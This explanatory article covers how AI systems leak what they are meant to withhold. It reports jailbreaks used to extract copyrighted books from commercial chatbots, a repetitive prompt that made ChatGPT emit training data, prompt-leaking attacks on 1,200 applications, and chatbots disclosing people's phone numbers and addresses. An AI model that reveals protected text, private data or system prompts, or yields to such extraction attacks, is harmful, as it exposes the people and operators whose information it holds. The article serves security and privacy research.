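# When AI systems reveal information or abilities they were meant to withhold: routes, harms, detection and severity

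## What an AI system's interface is meant to withhold

A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies offer these models to the public through chat windows, phone apps and connections for other software. The interface of a system built on such a model is everything a user can send to it or observe coming back, including text, the timing of a reply, its metadata and any action that follows. The interface is meant to withhold things such as passages of training data, hidden instructions, other people's records, the model's private reasoning and abilities that the company has blocked.

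A leak occurs when an AI system's interface gives someone information or an ability that the developer or operator meant to withhold from them. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company or person that builds a product on the model and offers it to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a shop with a customer assistant on its website is usually only an operator.

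### What each part of the system holds

Suppose a customer of that shop asks the assistant where a parcel is. The question first reaches the application, the shop's ordinary software, which checks the login, stores every customer's past conversations and account details, and tracks which records belong to which account. A fault at this stage can show one customer's history to another without involving the model.

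The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and results from tools. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator or developer, comes before the customer's messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, sorts messages by whether they come from OpenAI, the operator (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), the user, the model or the tools. OpenAI revised these rules in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern other matters. Users normally see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the tool traffic, and may not know that the rest exists. OpenAI may also add system messages whose contents operators never see. In the shop's case, the context might include the largest refund the assistant may grant and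 a staff note about the customer's earlier complaints, both of which may affect the answer but should not be shown to the customer.

The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. It can store passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Developers try to filter out some sensitive material before training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, which describes that model's safety work, mentions filtering to "reduce" personal information in the training data, a more modest aim than removing it. The model may also have abilities that its developer has trained it not to use. Many current models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the visible answer. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of the trace, partly because it may contain material that the company's policies would bar from an answer,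 and partly for competitive reasons.

To find the parcel, the model calls a tool, in this case a program that searches the order database. The result is added to the context and the model runs again, perhaps several times, before it answers. The database contains every customer's address, and the tool may have permission to fetch any of them. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, points out that nobody knows in advance which documents such a system will access, and that instructions hidden in a retrieved document can divert the model. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep records confidential is therefore weak protection, and some recent defences enforce the limits outside the model. Tools can also take actions such as sending email, and an email sent to the wrong address discloses its contents just as a chat reply would.

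Many systems add safeguard classifiers, separate models that block or reroute requests and answers they rate as dangerous. These are meant to keep users from abilities the developer has closed off. Developers have reason to keep the classifiers' exact boundaries private, since a person who knew them could look for a way around them. Users may not know the classifiers exist. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, observe that an interface can obscure content filters layered over a model, and so distort outsiders' impressions of how well the model performs.

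The returned answer comes last, and its text should contain the parcel's location and nothing else from the stores behind it. But the answer's length and the speed at which it arrives can each act as a side channel, meaning an observable property that carries information separately from the content.

### What counts as a leak

Whether an output is a leak depends on what the developer or operator intended the recipient to have, not only on what the output contains. In an example from OpenAI, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI's rules tell the model to comply even though the phone numbers are private, reasoning that a person who already has the content gains little from seeing it rearranged. The same table would be a leak if a system retrieved it from a university's database at a stranger's request.

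Operators do not always record what they intend a system to withhold. The shop, for example, may never have considered whether its assistant should name a supplier. One then has to infer the intention from who could previously see the information and what the product is for, and reasonable people may disagree about the result.

A wrong answer is not a leak. If the assistant invents an address, a courier may go to a stranger's home, but the assistant has not revealed any information the shop held. Invented and real addresses look alike, so confirming a leak usually requires comparing the answer with the original.

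Stealing a model's files is a separate problem because it bypasses the interface. An intruder who copies the weights from a server has defeated the developer's computer security, though the loss may be similar to one that occurs through the interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses "model stealing", in which a user trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. Those outputs alone may give the user much of what the developer was protecting.

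It is also not a leak when someone misuses output that the system was free to give. A fraudster can ask for a payment reminder, receive the same letter any bookkeeper would, and send it to ten thousand people who owe nothing. OpenAI notes that spam and scams are hard to address through the model's behaviour because the violation lies in how people use the text.

### One sentence, different readers

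Most personal information has some proper recipient. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds a theory of privacy on this fact, tying privacy to the norms of each social setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a later form of the theory, in which a norm specifies five things about a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes (such as with consent, in confidence or by legal requirement). Changing any one of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

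*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. Sharing the address is appropriate when the delivery team asks for it after checkout, but not when the retailer's marketing team asks for it after the same purchase. It is also inappropriate to tell a fellow shopper in a discussion about laptops, even one who works for a courier firm, because nobody in that discussion is arranging a delivery. If the shop's assistant wrote "The buyer lives at 12 Mill Lane", that would therefore be a routine answer to the delivery team but a leak to the fellow shopper.

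The marketing request is the difficult one because the purchase does require an address. Ebead and colleagues had language models act out conversations in which one character held private information and another tried to get it. In the baseline runs, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared the information with the rightful recipient and always refused when the asker had neither a need nor a suitable role. Wrongful disclosure was more common when a real process required the information but the wrong person asked for it than when the asker only had a relevant job elsewhere. The models were playing private individuals, so the experiment doesn't measure how often commercial assistants leak information, but it suggests that a genuine need for information can make the wrong recipient harder to recognise.

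A leak is not the same as a violation of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum explicitly declines to treat data leakage as a privacy harm in itself and asks only whether the flow of information is appropriate. A leaked system prompt, for example, may contain no personal details. Conversely, a shop that deliberately passes home addresses to its marketing team has not leaked them, because the system did what the operator intended, but it may well have violated its customers' privacy. Whether it did is a question for the data subject, the person the information is about, who may never have used the system, as when a customer sends a gift to someone else's address.

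### Stored information, conclusions and abilities

The address on Mill Lane is stored in a database, a context or the training data before anyone asks for it, whereas a conclusion exists only once the system works it out. Nissenbaum retells a story from Ruth Gavison about a priest who mentions at a party that the first person ever to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest warmly and reveals that he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can work out who he is. Language models make this kind of inference easy. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could have a model infer a person's demographic details from public posts. Deleting a sensitive record offers little protection if the harmless records around it still support the same conclusion.

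An ability is something the system can do for the user, such as writing malicious software. It leaks when a user gets help that the developer had blocked, often through a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The developer can't lock an ability away like a document, because the same general skill may serve both permitted and forbidden tasks. How much a leak matters depends on the capability gain, which is what the leak lets someone do beyond what available tools already allow.

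Any of these things can leak by accident or because someone provoked the leak. The shop's assistant might accidentally include the medical reason for an urgent delivery in a message to a courier, because the reason was in its context. In PrivacyLens, an earlier set of tests that *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises, leading models disclosed private information in more than 25% of interactions. A provoked leak comes from an input designed to cause it, either by the user or by whoever wrote a web page that the model reads. An accidental leak can also lead to provoked ones, when a user finds a fault by chance and then repeats the request to see what else comes out.

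### Why developers offer an interface at all

A developer could avoid much of this by publishing the model's weights and letting people run it themselves, as Meta and DeepSeek have done with some of their models. Shevlane makes the classic case against publishing the weights when a model could be dangerous. He argues that software is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

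His argument starts from the difficulty of sharing know-how selectively. An owner of facts can disclose some and keep others back, but someone who receives a technology with good and bad uses either knows too little to use it or knows enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, which then let them use the model without restriction.

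Shevlane adds that recipients can easily pass on information a developer has shared, and that the developer cannot take it back, which is serious when nobody can forecast a technology's effects well. Giving users access to a system is more flexible, because the developer can require a login, limit the number of queries, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. For these controls to last, the developer must also stop users from modifying the model or building their own version that lacks the controls.

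Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface also helps malicious people who have little technical skill. Published weights, by contrast, can be too expensive to run. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would cost at least $200,000. An interface may therefore restrict what each user can do while greatly increasing the number of users.

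The case for structured access also depends on the interface withholding what it should. A developer can close an account, but it cannot take back training data or dangerous instructions that the account holder has already copied, or keep them from spreading. This is the position Shevlane wanted developers to avoid. A developer is somewhat better off after a jailbreak, because it can still fix the weakness and prevent further use of the ability, though it cannot take back the answers already given.

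### How well a test detects a leak

Checking that assumption requires tests, and tests make mistakes. Suppose an auditor has a method for telling whether a document was in a model's training data, and tries it on 100 documents that were and 100 that were not. The method flags 30 of the first hundred and 10 of the second. Its true-positive rate, the share of real cases it flags, is 30%. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags by mistake, is 10%. The difference between them is the method's advantage:

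advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

An advantage of zero means the method is no better than guessing. A coin toss would flag about half of each group, and flagging every document would make both rates 100%, so each method has an advantage of zero.

Advantage does not depend on how many of the tested documents were in the training data. If the auditor runs the same method on 10,000 documents of which only 100 were in the training data, it will flag about 30 of those 100 and about 990 of the other 9,900, so about 3% of its flags will be correct. The method still does better than guessing, but a single flag is weak evidence that a document was in the training data.

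The way researchers choose the two groups also matters. Du and colleagues report that early tests of this kind appeared to succeed on the huge general datasets used in the first stage of training language models. But many of those studies had separated the two groups by date, so a method could score well by detecting differences between older and newer text. Under stricter conditions, the existing methods did about as well as random guessing. Their failure does not show that the models had memorised nothing.

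## Training data that reappears in answers

During training, a language model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For most text, general patterns such as grammar, common facts and the usual layout of a business letter are enough to improve the predictions. But no general pattern predicts the digits of one person's phone number or the exact wording of a page in a novel, so those predictions improve only if the weights store something close to the text itself.

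Each time a model trains on another copy of a passage, its weights move in the same direction again, so repetition makes memorisation more likely. Du and colleagues use this to explain why single documents from the first stage of training are hard to trace, because the model usually processes each one only once, among a huge variety of other text. Companies often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, specialised collection that it may process several times. The model memorises more of this collection as a result, which is a problem because it may include personal details or a company's private documents.

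Larger models memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and two other books, and the larger models were generally more likely to reproduce passages. Models also reproduce more when the prompt is longer, since a longer opening leaves fewer plausible continuations. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested a model with six billion weights on passages from its training data, many of which appeared there more than once. It completed 33% of them exactly when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when the prompt contained 450.

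A model may also contain text that nobody manages to extract. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, therefore separates memorisation, which concerns the model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. Extracting a text proves that the model memorised it, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it did not.

### With and without the opening words

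The usual laboratory test takes 100 tokens from a known training document, puts the first 50 in the prompt and checks whether the model writes the other 50 exactly. This suits a developer who has the training data and wants to know how much of it the model has memorised. It is less realistic for an outsider, because someone looking for a stranger's address doesn't usually have the sentence that came before it in the training document.

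Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 (published in 2021) that an outsider could manage without it. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a very large number of texts from little or no prompt, then used statistical signs of memorisation to pick out 1,800 for checking. They confirmed that 604 of these were training data. One gave a named person's email address, phone number, fax number and postal address, although those details came from only one training document. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, but a passage can be at risk without appearing widely on the web.

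Companies later trained their models to hold conversations. A chatbot given half a sentence tends to reply to it rather than finish it, so the standard test mostly fails even when the model has memorised the text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this with a repetitive prompt unrelated to the text they recovered. The prompt disrupted ChatGPT's conversational behaviour, and the model began to output training data word for word. The longest string was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

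### How much text counts as a copy

Outsiders can rarely compare a model's output with the company's training data. Unless somebody planted a canary in that data beforehand, they have to argue from the output alone that the model could not have produced the words by coincidence. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

The length of a reproduced passage matters because a model that has not memorised the text is much less likely to produce a long match than a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model predicts ordinary English well enough to give each correct next token a probability of one half. It would reproduce five tokens in a row about once in 32 attempts, and 50 in a row about once in a quadrillion.

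Requiring an exact match causes the opposite error of missing near-copies. In one case in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk*, the measured probability that the model would reproduce a passage exactly was zero, but the probability of a version within five small edits was about 86%. A reader would call that version a copy, but an exact-match test would not count it. Exact matches also become less likely as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will get 50 in a row right about 60% of the time, and 1,000 in a row almost never.

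### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and told it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the next words of the book, they kept asking the model to go on, without supplying any more of the text.

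Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that submits many randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

Their matching rule was stricter than the usual minimum. Software first found runs of identical words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and threw away anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined what was left across gaps of up to ten words and threw away anything shorter than 100. The score is the share of the book that survives:

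near-verbatim recall = matched words in surviving passages ÷ words in the whole book

Words inside the gaps do not count as matched. The rule misses some real copying, such as passages that come out in the wrong order, but a stock phrase cannot raise the score by itself. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
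|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The method failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. It failed in the same way for a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, which the researchers had included as a check.

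A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the score was low almost entirely because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the opening of each chapter, GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. On *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 scored zero even though it produced pages with the right characters and events. The rule correctly excluded those pages because they were something like a paraphrase.

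The table is not a ranking, because settings differed from model to model. The figures come from the most successful runs on books the researchers chose mainly because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised them heavily. They show what was possible with certain famous books in 2025 and can't be applied to an obscure novel or to later models. The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at that point.

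Experiments with fine-tuning, which several companies sell as a service, led to much larger claims. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

Cooper argues that the researchers' counting method cannot support that figure. They counted any match of five words or more across 100 outputs per excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. At the odds in the invented example above, 100 attempts would produce a given five-token phrase by chance about 96% of the time. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were meant to recall. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but a close summary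 can steer a model towards the original wording without sharing five words in a row. They reported no test on books the models could not have seen, which would have shown how large these effects were.

Cooper co-wrote the study with the stricter rule and so isn't neutral, but the objection is specific and seems right. It doesn't undermine the whole result, because the fine-tuned models also produced unbroken passages of several hundred words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorisation, but the 85–90% figure doesn't measure that.

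### Phone numbers and home addresses

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Her article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) describes this research as ongoing. In one of Guo's cases, a software developer in Israel began getting customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case in Spain, where customers of pharmacies and other businesses contacted a man by mistake at least eight times in three months.

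Memorisation is only one way a number can reach an answer. The chatbot may have copied it from a page it found by searching the web, or invented a number that happens to belong to somebody. It may also have attached a real number, memorised or found, to the wrong business. This last explanation would fit both of these cases, but neither account is enough to confirm it.

*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) offers a clearer example. Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years, and then an old home address. Both appeared in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, and ChatGPT had apparently found the PDF by searching. When asked for another number, ChatGPT gave one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area.

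Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give the journalist's number, in some cases after repeated pleading. Gemini did name him as the owner when he supplied a number, but he gives that number out freely. His informal test shows that companies had set different limits for the same request, but not how often any of these systems discloses contact details.

Whether a chatbot memorised a personal detail or fetched it from the web matters most to the person trying to get it removed. Taking down a web page should eventually stop a chatbot from revealing an address it fetched from that page, but not an address stored in its weights. A reasonable first check is to repeat the request with web search switched off, since a correct answer must then come from somewhere else. The check is not conclusive, because the model may have inferred the detail without ever storing it.

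### What developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on cleaned data emitted memorised text about ten times less often. But software that looks for duplicates will miss some reworded copies, and passages from a famous novel will remain in thousands of quotations and reviews even after a developer deletes every spare copy. A phone number may appear on many pages that otherwise have nothing in common. In the GPT-2 work, some memorised details came from a single document.

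Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two collections of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the odds of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, an outcome that had a 10% chance without someone's record has at most about an 11% chance with it, ignoring δ. Whatever an attacker does with the finished model, the record can have made little difference. If ε is 5, the multiplier is about 148 and the same calculation rules out nothing.

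Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much any one record can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise. The noise also obscures things the model should learn. Du and colleagues report that fine-tuning this way may make a model less useful, and that the trade-off is especially marked in the first stage of training. Google trained a small model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start and released it in 2025, but reported that it was roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

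The guarantee also protects individual records rather than people, and a record is often one document or a fixed stretch of text. Someone whose address appears in 50 documents gets much weaker protection than someone whose address appears in one.

Output filters block answers that match protected text, without changing the model itself. In Ahmed and colleagues' early experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes stopped returning text and pointed instead to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings that avoided this. A filter needs a list of what to protect, which is feasible for bestsellers but much less so for everyone's home address. It also has to catch slightly reworded copies without blocking legitimate quotation. If it checks each short reply separately, it may fail to block a book extracted over hundreds of replies.

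Deleting a source document after training doesn't affect the model, which answers using its weights, without looking up the original text. Engineers also can't cut the passage out of the weights, because its traces are generally spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. The certain way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and without the copies and quotations of it elsewhere in the data. For a large model, that is too expensive to do every time someone asks.

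Unlearning methods try to get a similar result more cheaply. Most adjust the weights of the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted text, while trying to preserve everything else. But a model's failure to produce the text is weak evidence that the text has been removed. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. OpenAI's training had made the model less likely to recite the articles, but they were still in the weights. The experiment did not test unlearning, but an unlearning method that only suppresses text would be open to the same attack. A convincing test of unlearning has to include further training as well as ordinary questions.

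### Whether a model contains a copy

Courts have had to decide how copyright law treats memorisation. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (case 42 O 14139/24).

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, but they disagreed about whether the models stored them. OpenAI maintained that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court had evidence that ChatGPT gave long stretches of the lyrics in reply to simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, without a jailbreak or an opening line. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that GEMA only had to show that the model could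 generate a recognisable version of a lyric, not where in the model it was stored.

The court found two acts of copying, one in the model and one in the answer (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A legal exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not memorisation in the model. If that ruling stands, an output filter would address only the copying in answers, because the copy in the weights would still infringe even if nobody saw it. The court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, 2025, *Regional Court of Munich I*).

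OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April that the company says the ruling misunderstands the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and keep no copies that anyone could simply call up. Learning statistical relationships is a fair description of training, but relationships precise enough to regenerate a lyric function in much the same way as a copy.

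Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported at the end of July that the same Munich court had taken this view again in a case against Suno, whose system generates music, and ordered the company to pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but still contains the work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the ruling directly contradicts one by the High Court in London. In November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, the High Court held that the model's weights did not store copies of the photographs and so were not an infringing copy.

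In two American cases about books, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, judges found that training a language model can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both cases noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Later plaintiffs therefore have good reason to look for such evidence, and Cooper says that some have already asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They would have more to prove even with sound evidence of extraction, because fair use depends partly on whether the output could replace the original in the market. Few people would spend $120 and make several hundred requests to avoid buying a novel, but the Gemini run recovered three-quarters of a novel for less than the price of a paperback.

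## Instructions and private data held in the model's context

Removing a passage from a model's weights is difficult, but an operator can keep text out of the context by not sending it. However, the model needs much of what is in its context to do its tasks. An assistant can't apply a refund limit it never receives or arrange a meeting without the user's calendar. Operators therefore send the model text that users shouldn't see, and many add an instruction to keep it confidential.

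### A secret the model has to read

Ordinary software checks who is asking before it fetches a private record. If the check fails, the record never reaches the part of the program that writes the reply. A language model has no such check between parts of its context. For each token it writes, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every token already in the context, and the model draws most heavily on those with the highest weights. In the shop's case, the staff note about the customer's complaints, the instruction to keep the note private and the customer's own message all go into the same calculation.

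An instruction to keep a note private is just more text in the model's context. It makes the model less likely to repeat the note, because developers train models to follow instructions, but the model can still use the note. No access control protects it, so whether it stays private depends on how the model behaves each time. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) suggests that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that this attention lets the word influence the answer. The paper cites an earlier test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models revealed private information 39–57% of the time despite instructions to protect it.

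### System prompts from 1,200 applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often this kind of secrecy fails in products people use. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms that host assistants built by outside developers: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and similar services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application requests that security communities had published, ten times each, and counted a leak only if the application's developer confirmed it or two researchers agreed that the same text kept coming back.

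Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts. The share ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. The researchers needed only existing methods, so someone with little skill could probably have obtained most of the same prompts.

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 550, had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. That figure alone doesn't show whether such instructions help, because nobody saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had one, roughly 80% of the applications with an instruction would still have leaked, so the instructions may have stopped some leaks but can't have stopped most of them.

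What the leaked prompts contained varied a good deal:

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as the names and settings of tools | 5.1% |
| Material from private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as passwords for other services | 1.6% |
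| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The access secrets are the most serious leaks, although they appeared in only about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had written the key to a mapping service into the system prompt. Anyone who obtained the prompt could use the service on the developer's account. Most of the other leaks revealed only how an application worked, and people disagree about how much that matters.

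### Whether a system prompt should be a secret

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer gains little by learning it. But if only the model enforces it, a customer may be able to get the model to ignore it without seeing the prompt. In OWASP's view, the leak only exposes the underlying fault, which is that the bank left the decision to the model.

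Yang and colleagues describe a vulnerability in the coding assistant Windsurf. Attackers could use what they learned from its leaked prompt to misuse a tool and take sensitive configuration files. Hiding the prompt better would have slowed them down, but the tool would still have lacked proper protection. OWASP notes that people can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application and watching how it responds.

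Many developers see their prompts differently. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property and compare them to the core logic of a conventional program. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application is often little more than a system prompt on top of somebody else's model, so anyone who copies the prompt copies most of the product. Some developers in the study had explicitly marked their prompts confidential.

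OWASP's advice is persuasive for passwords and permissions, which operators can move out of the prompt. It is less useful to a developer whose valuable material is the wording itself, since the model can't follow wording it doesn't receive. Even so, the measured leak rates suggest that a business shouldn't depend on keeping its prompt secret. It is less clear how much a leaked prompt helps a competitor. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the leaked text resembled the original, and acknowledge that this doesn't show how useful the text would be to someone building a copy.

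OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "hidden context exposure" among the ten risks. The security company Akamai describes it as a broader version of system prompt leakage. The broader name suits current assistants, whose contexts may hold retrieved documents and notes about the user as well as a system prompt.

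### Protection and usability

Yang and colleagues also tested seven existing defences. They collected 50 system prompts of the kind people use in real applications, 200 leaking attempts for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model then scored, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt came out and how good the ordinary answers were. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the average scores were:

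| Defence | Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wording-based defences | Add protective text to the prompt | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks answers for signs of a leak | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.11 | 4.36 |
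| AREA (the researchers' own) | Keeps the prompt and adds learned numbers | 1.40 | 7.13 |

With extra wording, the assistants stayed useful but still revealed much of the prompt. PromptKeeper assumes that innocent answers are more statistically alike than they are in practice, so it mistook many of them for leaks. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leave no readable prompt for the model to repeat, but they learn to imitate the prompt's effects from a limited set of examples, so the assistant loses rules that the examples don't cover.

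The researchers designed AREA after comparing the model's attention in successful and failed attempts. In successful ones, the model gave more weight to the user's request and less to the secrecy instruction, from the first token of the reply. The difference starts small but can become large because attention turns raw scores into weights using exponentials, so a token whose score is higher by one gets about 2.7 times the weight. These measurements show that the shift accompanies leaks, but they don't establish that it causes them.

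AREA inserts a short series of learned numbers just after the secrecy instruction. Training adjusts these numbers so that the instruction receives more attention, attempts to extract the prompt get a fixed refusal, and ordinary answers stay mostly unchanged. Training took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end processor, and it requires access to the model's weights, which a platform may have but a shop renting a model usually doesn't.

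The comparison favours AREA, though its designers also built the benchmark and the main tests used three fairly small open models. The designers found a similar advantage on models with up to about 70 billion weights. They also tested an unrealistically strong attacker, using software to pick out the most successful attempts by comparing the answers with the real prompt. Against this attacker, AREA increasingly leaked paraphrases of the prompt.

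All these scores measure whether an answer resembles the protected text, but an answer can reveal what is in the context without resembling that text.

### Stories that give away a word

Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 words included "violin", "patience" and "copper", and none appeared in the story written to conceal it. A second model, normally another copy of the writer, then read two stories and had to say which one went with a particular word. It chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing.

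The clues were often obvious. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the reader named the word on its first try. The reader named the exact word within 20 tries in 14 of 30 trials with Opus. The reader could also be a different model from the writer. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to the right words 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

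A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, made Opus and GPT-5.4 steer so far away from it that the reader was right only 25% of the time for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. Scores so far below 50% still reveal information about the word, because someone who knows that the writer is avoiding it can reverse each answer and be right 75% or 91% of the time. However, the reader named the exact word less often under the stronger instruction, in only 2 of 210 trials across all seven models, down from 45.

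Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an odd example of the same thing. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. When the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could pick that one out because it had no lighthouse.

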